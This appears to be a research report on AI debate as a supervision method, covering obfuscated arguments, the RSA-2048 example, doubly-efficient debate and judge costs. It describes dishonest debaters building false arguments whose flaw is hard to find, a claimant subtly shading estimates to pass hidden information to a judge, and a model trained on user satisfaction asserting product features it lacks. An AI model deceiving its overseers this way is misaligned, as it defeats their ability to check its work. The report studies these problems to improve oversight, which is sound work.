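# Who should bear the cost of refuting plausible fabrications in adversarial AI oversight

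## Debate as a way to supervise AI, and the costs a refutation involves

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which one won. Both systems learn from the verdict, which serves as their reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate*. They based it on the conjecture that lying takes more effort than refuting a lie.

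Developers shape a model's behaviour largely by scoring it. A person or a program rates the model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This goes wrong when the rater cannot tell good work from bad. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) warned that when nobody knows the true answer, almost any reward scheme is likely to favour what sounds plausible to the supervisor over what the model believes. Having experts check the work thoroughly can be too expensive. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*), so a developer training a model to draft contracts would want every passage to be right, but could not afford to pay experts to read a whole contract for each training example.

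Some work avoids this problem because a machine can check it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, and came with no paper that a person could read. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the Lean community certified the result the next day. Contracts and research reports have no such checker. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person five to fifteen days, and that might sabotage the work by producing false results. It proposes a second, equally capable system that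 is rewarded for pointing out errors.

### The 2018 game

Debate is a zero-sum game. Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough counter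 to Alaska. Once training is over, the developer can skip the argument and take the opening answer.

In this report, the claimant is the debater who proposes and defends an answer, and the objector is the debater who attacks it. Each debater plays both parts in the holiday example. For instance, Bob is the claimant for Bali, and Alice is the objector. Later versions of the game usually fix the roles, with Alice as claimant and Bob as objector.

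Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say experiments must test whether this holds in a given setting, but they give reasons to expect it. An objector needs to find only one flaw. Competitive debaters lose marks for every opposing argument they leave unanswered, but in this game a single broken step defeats the whole case. This rule also keeps debates short. The full justification for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows only the branch that two strong opponents thought most worth contesting. Similarly, an amateur who watches one game of Go between professionals learns something about which player is stronger without understanding the moves.

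Lies also have to fit the surrounding facts. In an informal version of the game, human debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. A liar who said the cat's green eye was a blade of grass then had to explain why there was no green above or below it. Finally, the two debaters can be copies of one model, so neither should be much cleverer than the other. The paper concedes that a claimant much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies that the opponent cannot refute.

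The paper's one formal experiment tested how much it helps to make a dishonest debater commit to its claim in advance. Two programs with access to an image of a handwritten digit took turns revealing single pixels, six in all, to a judge that had no other information about the image. The judge was an image classifier that named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won 88.9% of games when the dishonest one had to name its digit at the start, and 74.4% when the dishonest one could adapt its claim during the game. With four pixels the gap was wider, at 85.2% against 59.7%.

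So commitment helps a great deal. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how much effort refutation takes, because both programs could see the whole picture and the honest one had the right answer from the start. It had to work out which pixels would persuade the judge, but it never had to discover that its opponent was wrong.

### What perfect debaters could settle

The theoretical case for debate comes from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, H can decide only the easy questions, a class called P. If one debater may hand H a piece of evidence to check, the reach extends to NP, the questions whose answers are easy to verify once someone supplies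 the evidence. With an opponent in the game, the answer to a question q is yes when Alice has an opening x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, this formula captures the class PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge under which best play by both debaters produces the right answer.

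Their example is counting primes. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and after about a hundred rounds only one number is left. The judge can therefore settle a question about roughly 10³⁰ numbers by doing some subtraction and testing whether one number is prime.

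Bob needs the true count to know which half to point at. The fastest method the paper cites for finding it would take on the order of 2⁵⁰ steps, about a million billion. If Alice made her number up, she did none of this computation. The theorem doesn't account for this difference because it lets both debaters compute without limit.

It also assumes a judge who makes no mistakes, but real judges make many. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar science and technology. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but more than two in five verdicts were still wrong. A theoretical analysis, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), found that noise in the judge's feedback can harm the debaters' learning out of proportion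 to the amount of noise.

Barnes and Christiano describe the hope that debaters would not need unlimited computing power, because a model's compressed ways of understanding a subject would replace the exponential work. After running debates with human debaters, they judged this too optimistic, partly because they kept encountering obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can feasibly locate. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can trust only what that debater has the resources to verify.

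Debate's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can be proved for some debate rules if the computation breaks down into steps that a human could judge. That is a significant condition, because the human-readable version of a model's reasoning may be far too long for anyone to write out.

### Five separate costs

"Harder" covers several kinds of difficulty, which different rules can place on different parties. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that helps to distinguish them. One AI system writes a large change to a piece of software and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first system traces the function and defends it. The reviewer disputes one step, a call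 to a library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the version in use differs from the documented one. A human judge can then look up the version and decide, without having understood the rest of the code.

The refutation cost consists of finding a flaw and showing it to the judge. Before responding, the reviewer had to find the flaw by reading the code, running it and identifying the library as a possible cause. It then had to show the judge the flaw by tracing it from the function down to the version number. A debater can find a flaw but fail to demonstrate it. Irving and colleagues touch on this when they suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which they expect would make deliberate lies trivial to discover "if not to refute".

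Debate also takes up the judge's time, though in theory only a little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the debate and the question a judge has to read. Suppose Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation of m operations, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result at that spot and the two inputs to it, which comes to log₂(m) + 3 bits. For a computation of about a million operations, that is 23 bits. This figure excludes the debaters' own work, and the proof again assumes they have unlimited computing power.

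Some debates end without anyone showing that an argument is flawed or that it is free of flaws, so a default rule has to decide who wins. In classic debate, the burden falls on the objector. Buhl and colleagues note that a debater who cannot identify a flaw in the opponent's argument loses. A designer could choose the opposite rule. Under either rule, the default matters most when finding the flaw takes a lot of work, because those are the debates in which the search fails.

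The last cost is a charge against a debater's score, either for making a move at all or for making a bad one. Barnes and Christiano used a mild form, in which a debater gives up a little score to choose which part of the argument the next round will examine. They introduced it to stop dishonest debaters from asking the same question forever. Courts do something similar with fee-shifting, where one side has to pay some or all of the other's legal costs.

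### What a trained model can bear

The phrase "bearing the cost" has to be defined differently for a model than for a person, because a model doesn't lose personal time when it refutes nonsense.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a single model to play both roles in debates about mathematics problems. As Alice it wrote a solution, and as Bob it criticised one. A weaker model judged each debate eight times. If Alice won six of the eight votes, she scored 0.75 and Bob scored 0.25. Both scores were used to update the same weights. Bob also lost score in proportion to how far his critique exceeded its word limit.

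The developer pays for all the computation, whichever debater uses it. Roughly half of each training batch went to Bob's critiques, and Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, so Alice's solutions took longer to reach their best. Moving work from the objector to the claimant saves the developer money only if the claimant can do it more cheaply. The developer could also drop some of the work. On programming and logic tasks, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that a single critique gave most of the benefit of a longer debate with less computation.

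The rules can distribute only reward between the roles, so a trained model bears a cost when it is required to do some work, loses if a doubt stays open, or forfeits score. Required work matters because a model that cannot do it loses, and training then makes whatever the model did in that role less likely. The work itself does not deter a model the way it deters a person.

### Lies, and claims made without regard to truth

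The central claim is about lies, but much of what models get wrong isn't lying. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshitting in *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986. Nobody can lie, he wrote, "unless he thinks he knows the truth". A bullshitter needs no view about what is true and says whatever suits his purpose. A statement can be both a lie and bullshit. In *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, Stokke and Fallis (2025) describe an orator who tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree to look patriotic, while believing it to be false. Under the test they suggest, a speaker is not guided by the truth if she would say the same thing, for the same reason, whether or not she believed it.

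Models trained to please can come close to failing that test. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a small open model, Llama-3-8b, act as a shopping assistant for people who wanted a product with a particular feature. When the model had no information about the feature, it said the product had it 20.9% of the time before training on user satisfaction and 84.5% afterward. When the model had information that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model seemed more to have stopped reporting the facts than to have become confused about them. Liang and colleagues also propose a measure of this indifference, 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the probability a model internally assigns to a statement and whether it asserts the statement. A speaker whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores near 1, while a consistent liar scores near 0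 because its claims are reliably the opposite of its beliefs.

"Fabrication" here means a false claim with plausible support, whether or not the claimant can identify where it is false. A claimant that is lying has information that would help refute the claim, and an opponent with the same weights probably has it too. If the claimant never worked out whether its answer was true, it has no such information to share, and the opponent has to find the error without that help.

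### The question

Which debater should have to do the work when a fabrication is harder to refute than to produce, and which should lose if the work isn't done? An answer would assign each of the five costs and specify the kind of claim for which the assignment holds. It would have to let an honest claimant win without doing vastly more work than it took to solve the problem. A dishonest claimant should gain nothing by making a claim harder to refute, and an objector should gain nothing by inventing doubts. The judge's share of the work must always stay small. Proofs can establish some of this under stated assumptions, but only training runs can show whether models learn the intended behaviour. The answer may also differ from one cost to the next, since the debater who has to search for flaws need not be the one who loses when the search finds nothing.

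## How a false argument can be cheap to build and costly to fault

The main evidence that a fabrication can take more work to refute than to produce comes from debates between people. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began running debates in which people who knew some physics stood in for the AI systems and people who knew little physics judged them. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other tried to win with a clearly worse one. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reasoned that if no rules could get honest answers out of human experts, training AI systems with superhuman expertise would probably be hard too.

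### The physics debates

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that take careful thought but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts (it stays the same). The team wanted questions that smart judges often got wrong, that debaters could reliably get right, and that no single argument would settle. They aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

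At first, the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who tended to rush, judged the transcripts. The team then switched to very smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour judging, but the debates still didn't work reliably. For later rounds, Barnes and Christiano screened the judges they recruited online, accepting people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. They wanted judges who were attentive but would still find the debate questions hard.

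Many of the early failures came from how hard it was to show a flaw to the judge. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a question of their own. Another dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. This debater took "the iceberg" to mean only the ice when challenged on the displacement, and to include the air when challenged on the spilling. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a similar weakness in theory, which is that some misleading arguments take so much argument to disprove that a dishonest debater can stall until the judge loses patience and goes with a first impression.

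The team dealt with these tactics by changing the rules. Each round now narrowed the debate to one disputed claim. They also added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the later rounds and so can't adjust its definitions to suit them. (Nobody can copy a person, so in one version for human debaters a teammate who has read only the earlier rounds answers instead.)

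These rules didn't help when the honest debater couldn't find the flaw. Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt farther from one pipe than from another. She believed that without friction it must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but didn't know where the flaw was, even though she had built the argument herself.

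By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that a dishonest debater could often deliberately build a false argument whose mistake is hard to find, and they had no fix. They published argument trees for false answers to three physics questions, about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each tree splits an answer into smaller questions whose answers are supposed to support it. They saw no easier way to find the mistake in any of the trees than to look at every node.

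### RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. RSA, a widely used encryption system, is secure only if nobody can find the prime factors of numbers like this one. Showing that such a number has factors is much easier. If a number N is prime, then a^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N, for any a that N doesn't divide. Any other remainder proves that N is composite without giving a factor. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea, and a computer can run it on RSA-2048 in a fraction of a second.

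Suppose the claimant says that RSA-2048 is prime. In Barnes and Christiano's version, the claimant picks a number X and makes two assertions:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The claimant chooses X so that a factor seems about equally likely to be above or below it. The objector knows from the primality test that at least one assertion is false, but has no idea which.

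Both can be false, because the number has two prime factors and X may fall between them. The example is cleaner if the claimant only denies that there is a prime factor no larger than the number's square root, which is enough because every composite number has one. RSA-2048 has exactly one in that range, so whenever the claimant splits the range in two, only one half contains it. The objector picks a half, the claimant splits it again, and so on until one number is left, which the judge can test by division.

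The square root of RSA-2048 is a little under 2¹⁰²⁴, so an objector who could always name the false half would narrow the range to a single number, the factor, in about 1,024 choices. Winning this debate reliably is therefore as hard as factoring RSA-2048. The claimant only has to name a midpoint in each round, while an objector who guesses has a one in two chance of picking the false half, and about a one in a million chance of picking it twenty times in a row.

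Nobody had published the factors of RSA-2048 as of December 5, 2026. That day, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found weaknesses in some internet cryptography while testing unreleased AI models, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026). An Anthropic paper from November 30 had already started rumours that RSA was broken, but Ferreira (2026) explains in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* that the paper was about theoretical attacks on newer algorithms. If somebody does factor RSA-2048, the example can use a longer number, unless the method is fast enough to factor numbers of any practical length.

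### Spreading one error over many sub-claims

Barnes and Christiano also describe how to build such arguments in ordinary language. The claimant picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it helps support the answer. The claimant then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each statement in the same way. After many repetitions, the claimant is either defending something true or has accumulated many false assumptions to use.

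The appendix to their post does this in formal logic. Let F be a false claim. The claimant chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and A ⇒ F ("A implies F"). An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false. It is A ⇒ F if A is true, and A itself if A is false.

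To defend A, the claimant picks another uncertain statement, B, and asserts B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To defend A ⇒ F, the claimant picks C and asserts C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). There are now four sub-claims, and one of them is false:

| A | B or C | The only false sub-claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| False | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| True | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
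| True | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If A, B and C are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, each row has a probability of one quarter.

The claimant can keep splitting claims into sub-claims. For any statement G and any new statement P, the claims P ⇒ G and (P ⇒ G) ⇒ G together imply G. Both are true if G is true, but if G is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether P is true. So when the original claim is false, splitting every sub-claim again doubles their number and still leaves only one false.

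If each claim splits in two, a random check after d levels finds the error with probability 1/2ᵈ, which is 25% at two levels, about 0.1% at ten and about one in a million at twenty. A judge who checked 100 different sub-claims would catch the error 9.8% of the time at ten levels and 0.01% of the time at twenty. The claimant's work grows much more slowly, because a debate follows only one branch. At two assertions per round, a debate twenty levels deep takes forty assertions, while a complete search would cover more than a million sub-claims. Splitting each claim into more parts makes the search harder. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' simple model, with q parts at each level, the chance of finding the error is 1/q after one level and 1/q² after two.

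The RSA example ends with a number that the judge can test, but the logic example doesn't. To see that B ⇒ A is false, a judge has to know that A is false, and an objector who knew that could have picked the right half at the start. So the logic example shows how thinly a claimant can spread one error, but not how a judge would recognise the error on reaching it.

Counting problems have the same weakness, even though they end in something checkable. Barnes and colleagues imagine debaters who can count exactly over short intervals but have to estimate over long ones. The debaters happen to know the true total for one long interval, and the claimant overstates it by eight. The claimant splits the excess evenly between the two halves, so each half is off by about four, which is too little for the objector's estimates to detect. After a few more rounds, the excess in any one interval is only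 one, and the objector has to guess which half contains it. With twenty rounds of halving, the objector's chance of ending on an interval with an error is roughly 8 in 2²⁰, or one in 131,000. The same strategy would work in the prime-counting debate that Irving and colleagues used to explain their theorem, if the debaters had limited computing power.

### Why knowing that a flaw exists is not enough

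The objector in these examples knows that the conclusion is false. Even so, the judge has reason not to accept the objection "one of your steps is wrong, but I can't tell which," because a dishonest objector can make the same objection to a true argument.

Suppose the claimant now argues, correctly, that RSA-2048 is composite. The claimant says that a certain lemma is true, that the lemma implies the primality test never mislabels a prime as composite, and that the test labels RSA-2048 as composite. A dishonest objector replies that there must be a mistake somewhere in the proof, but that the proof is too long to say where. The judge can ask to see individual steps. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated argument.

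Checking a few steps at random tells a judge little about whether a long argument is sound. Suppose the judge thinks an argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one false step among 1,024. Finding one randomly chosen step correct lowers the probability of a flaw from 50% to 49.98%. Lowering it to 10% would require finding about 910 steps correct, or more than 930,000 if the argument had 2²⁰ steps.

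So no default rule works well for such arguments. If an objector can win without naming a flawed step, they can defeat any long true argument with the same objection. If that objection fails, a claimant can win with any obfuscated argument. In an interview on Filan's AI safety podcast (Filan, 2021), Barnes gave an example of the second case, in which a debater says that RSA-2048 has no factors and offers as proof that the opponent can't name any.

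An honest claimant could avoid this problem by convincing the judge that the objector would have found a flaw if there were one. Barnes and Christiano list three ways this can fail. The claim about the objector may be false, the claimant may not know whether it is true, or the claimant may know it only from experience, such as having seen many similar problems, and be unable to convey that in a debate.

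Honest arguments can also look bad for ordinary reasons. An expert often reaches an answer through intuitions that a layperson doesn't share, and then has to defend it with a much longer argument that avoids them. Barnes and Christiano drew partial argument trees for two honest answers, and each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree filled in. The largest disagreement over any final statement was between about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of something to favour the honest side. Doubts this small can add up. If an argument needs thirty independent steps to hold, it has a 29% chance of being right when each step has a 96% chance, and a 74% chance when each step has a 99% chance.

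### Proposed ways out

One reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. That would probably work for RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano don't believe the example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest side could explain that checking a primality proof is far easier than factoring. Failing to find a mistake in the proof is therefore good evidence that the proof is correct, whereas failing to find a factor is only weak evidence that the number is prime.

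The suggestion works less well for physics. The reply in the comments was that it would be the obvious next step, but that an expert's suspicion often amounts to having solved many problems and feeling that one approach will get messy. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, she might find an argument from forces fishy because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but that in a debate about quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable approach looked like. The judge has the same problem in every subject that debate is supposed to help with. To prove that energy arguments tend to work better, a model might have to go back through all the problems it was trained on, and it won't have a record of them.

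Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance, so that each can quote the other's unsupported statements. This works only when the arguments are short enough to write down. In complexity theory terms, it reduces the class of questions that debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, the class for which a randomised checker can verify a proof of polynomial length.

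*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting the objector set a test. For RSA-2048, the objector multiplies two secret primes to make a new number, then asks a copy of the claimant that hasn't seen the debate whether the number has factors in certain intervals. If the copy says there are none, the objector can move the debate to the new number, produce the factors and win. If the copy says it doesn't know, the objector must return to the original argument and pick a step there.

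The test requires questions that the objector can create along with their answers, and that the claimant can't tell apart from the real ones. Some problems don't allow this. For certain puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a way nobody can feasibly reverse, it is hard to create even one puzzle along with its solution. A commenter asked what would stop the claimant from answering "I don't know". The reply was that this answer would count against the claimant only if the test question were known to be about as hard as the original, and that nobody had found a useful way to state that condition formally.

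Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes later described the difference between the two RSA arguments in a way that might help in designing rules. Debaters who understand the mathematics can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma in the primality proof is correct, but nothing they understand lets them work out which interval contains a factor. If judges had rules for detecting this difference, they could trust some long, fragile arguments, because the debaters would have noticed a false step. Nobody has shown how to write such rules in general.

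### How strong the evidence is

The mathematical examples prove that obfuscated arguments exist, but there is little evidence that dishonest debaters can produce them for most questions. A reader asked whether the team had shown its transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, and was told "Not systematically". The people who built the arguments and those who failed to refute them belonged to the same small group. A physicist seeing the iceberg tree for the first time might have spotted the mistake in a few minutes.

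Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that the method worked. They had come up with a number of these arguments, looked them over, and judged that someone could get good at making them with practice. In 2025 she was more doubtful. She thought it plausible that the recipe fails for arbitrary claims, and that the honest debaters had used poor tactics when they could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the same experiments to suggest that debaters are likely to drift towards obfuscation in some settings, because it "emerged naturally". That seems too strong, because although the Bernoulli argument did come up unplanned, the team was also searching for dishonest strategies that would break its rules. But the experiments could also understate the danger, since people may be worse than AI models at making such arguments,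 as the reply to the reader's question noted.

Later work hasn't resolved the problem of obfuscated arguments. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that they were not a significant problem in free-text debates between people who could quote evidence to the judge. But finding a passage to quote is much easier than finding a bad step in a chain of physics reasoning, and the study leaves harder questions to future work. Irving said in 2025 that the experiments since the original paper had been too small to detect the problem, so its absence from them means little. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, still treats the problem as open. Barnes would like to see new experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and would count them a success only if the judges reached the right answer very reliably.

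## Requiring the claimant to write out every step

An obfuscated argument works because the claimant leaves most of it unwritten. A designer could therefore require the claimant to write out the entire argument, in steps small enough for a person to check, before the objector replies. The objector would then have to name a wrong step, and the judge would look only at that step.

### Making a debater commit

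This rule grew out of cross-examination, the questioning of an earlier copy of the opponent. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, a claimant says there are five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". The correct count is four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The objector asks a copy of the claimant what "between" means. The copy answers that it means more than 5 and at most 10, a range that contains only one prime, 7. If the copy had included 5, the objector would have attacked the addition instead, because the claimant would have counted 5 twice.

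Under such questioning, a liar has to settle every detail in advance or risk a contradiction. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose answers a computer can verify in exponential time given exponentially long evidence. Copies of the claimant answer questions about single bits of that evidence, and the objector shows the judge a wrong step or a pair of conflicting answers, so the judge never reads the full evidence. But both debaters need to be able to navigate an exponentially large argument.

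In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues kept the commitment but gave up the exponential length. They call a debate doubly efficient when honest debaters need only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. The task is a computation of T steps. Its instructions can be in ordinary language, and some steps can call for a human judgement, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The debate has three stages:

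1. The claimant writes out the result of every step.
2. The objector names one step and the earlier results it depends on.
3. The judge reads those results and checks the step. The claimant wins if the step is right, and the objector wins if it is wrong.

An honest objector finds the wrong step by running the computation and comparing each result with the claimant's. If the claimant's final answer is false, the two records must differ somewhere. The claimant's step at the first difference is wrong, because its inputs were still correct. A lying claimant gains nothing from unlimited computing power, because it still has to write a wrong result somewhere.

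### What each party pays

The table omits constant factors, and l is the length of the question the judge may need to ask a person.

| Party | Work | With T = 1,048,576 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimant | Runs the computation once and writes it out: T log T | About 21 million operations |
| Honest objector | Runs the computation once and compares: T log T | About 21 million operations |
| Judge | Looks up a few results and checks one step: l log T | At most one human judgement |

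The factor of log T comes from keeping track of a position in the record, which takes about 20 bits here. Refuting a false answer takes the objector about as much computation as producing a true one. The objector needs no more than that, whereas in the RSA-2048 debate it had to factor the number while the claimant named midpoints.

That debate is unfair because the objector can't feasibly compute which half of the range contains a factor of RSA-2048, not because the claim is split in half. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a halving version of their own debate, in which the claimant states only the midpoint of the computation, the objector picks the half that contains an error, and they repeat this until one step is left. An honest objector always picks correctly, because it can run the first half and check the claimed midpoint. But the judge has to read roughly log T snapshots of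 the computation's whole memory, which writing out every step avoids.

The full record also lets the claimant safely win by default when the objector doesn't name a flaw. If the objector can rerun the complete record, its failure to name a flaw is good evidence that the record is correct, whereas the same failure with an obfuscated argument is little evidence either way. A dishonest objector can't win by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, because it has to name a step and the judge will find that step correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on this default after training, when no person judges the debates and users trust the claimant's answer unless the objector points out a flaw. That is safe only if the trained objector checks every step. The theorem shows that a winning strategy exists and is computationally feasible, but not that training will find it.

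When the claimant has to find a solution as well as check it, the theorem also leaves out the work of finding it. It assumes the honest claimant is given the solution and its justification, and counts only the work of verifying them.

### When people disagree about a step

So far, every human judgement has had one fixed answer, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover judgements on which people differ. Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. For each study, the claimant estimates the probability that a person would see a clear methodological flaw. The debaters then draw a yes or no answer at random, with that probability of a yes. Each contributes part of the randomness, so neither can rig the draw. If the claimant says 75% and the objector disputes it, the judge asks a group of raters. The claimant wins if close to three quarters of them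 see a flaw.

Small errors in these estimates can add up. The number K measures how sensitive the final answer is to them: if every human probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements needed to settle a dispute grows with the square of K but doesn't depend on T. In the protocol as printed, the judge collects 192d² ln 100 judgements, where d is 150K, or nearly 20 million for one disputed step when K is 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a slightly different version of the proof in Lean, and they advise readers to trust the constants in that version if in doubt.

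Better constants would not help much with a sensitive argument. Suppose a conclusion needs 1,000 separate human judgements to all be "yes". If the probability of each "yes" falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance of getting all 1,000 falls from 100% to 37%. K is then about 1,000, and the printed formula requires nearly 20 trillion judgements. In general, the method saves the judge work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. Even then, it guarantees only that the honest side wins a single debate at least 60% of the time, so a developer would have to repeat the debate and take the majority verdict.

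Adding more raters doesn't help when people make the same mistake. In slides presenting the work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that debaters may exploit questions that human judges systematically get wrong, and they list this as an open problem.

The judge also has to tolerate small errors in the claimant's estimates, and a claimant can exploit this. When K is 1, the judge accepts any estimate within 1/600 of the raters' share. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a claimant that shades its estimates slightly to convey something the judge never asked about. It can do this without hurting its chance of winning, and the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for estimates that err in the same direction over many rounds. This limits how much the claimant can shade its estimates, but the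 judge has to do the extra work.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the judge's share more exactly. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the question and the debate that a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict, provided the honest debater plays perfectly. They prove that this number is at most log₂(s) + 3 for any question that a circuit of s gates can answer, where each gate combines two bits into one.

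If the claimant writes out the outputs of 1,048,576 gates (2²⁰), the judge reads the 23 bits given earlier, 20 of which identify the disputed gate. Doubling the circuit adds one bit, so the judge reads 43 bits for a circuit of about a trillion gates (2⁴⁰). The judge can't do much better with another protocol. If the answer depends on every bit of a question n bits long, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, or about 20 for a million-bit question. Letting the judge choose at random what to read lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

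These figures leave out the objector's search. In the circuit debate that search is bounded, because the objector can check the written gates one by one. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to every problem in PSPACE by adding a stage to an ordinary debate. After the debaters finish arguing, the claimant writes out the judge's computation of the verdict, and the objector points to an error in it. This reduces only the judge's work. In the RSA-2048 debate, the judge follows the objector's choices to a single number and tests it by division. If a circuit of 2²⁴ gates could do this, the judge would need to read only 27 bits, but the objector would still have had to factor RSA-2048 to reach that number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge can still read so few bits when the debaters have limited computing power.

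Bits are also a poor measure of a person's time. Checking a gate means looking up one line of a small table, while deciding whether a contract clause is ambiguous may mean reading other clauses. People also make mistakes when they check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts the theory of debate, where the judge is an algorithm that occasionally consults people, with a setting where a person does the checking. Its guarantees for the second setting need two error rates for each round: how often the check passes a false claim, and how often the person performs the check incorrectly.

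### What the claimant has to write

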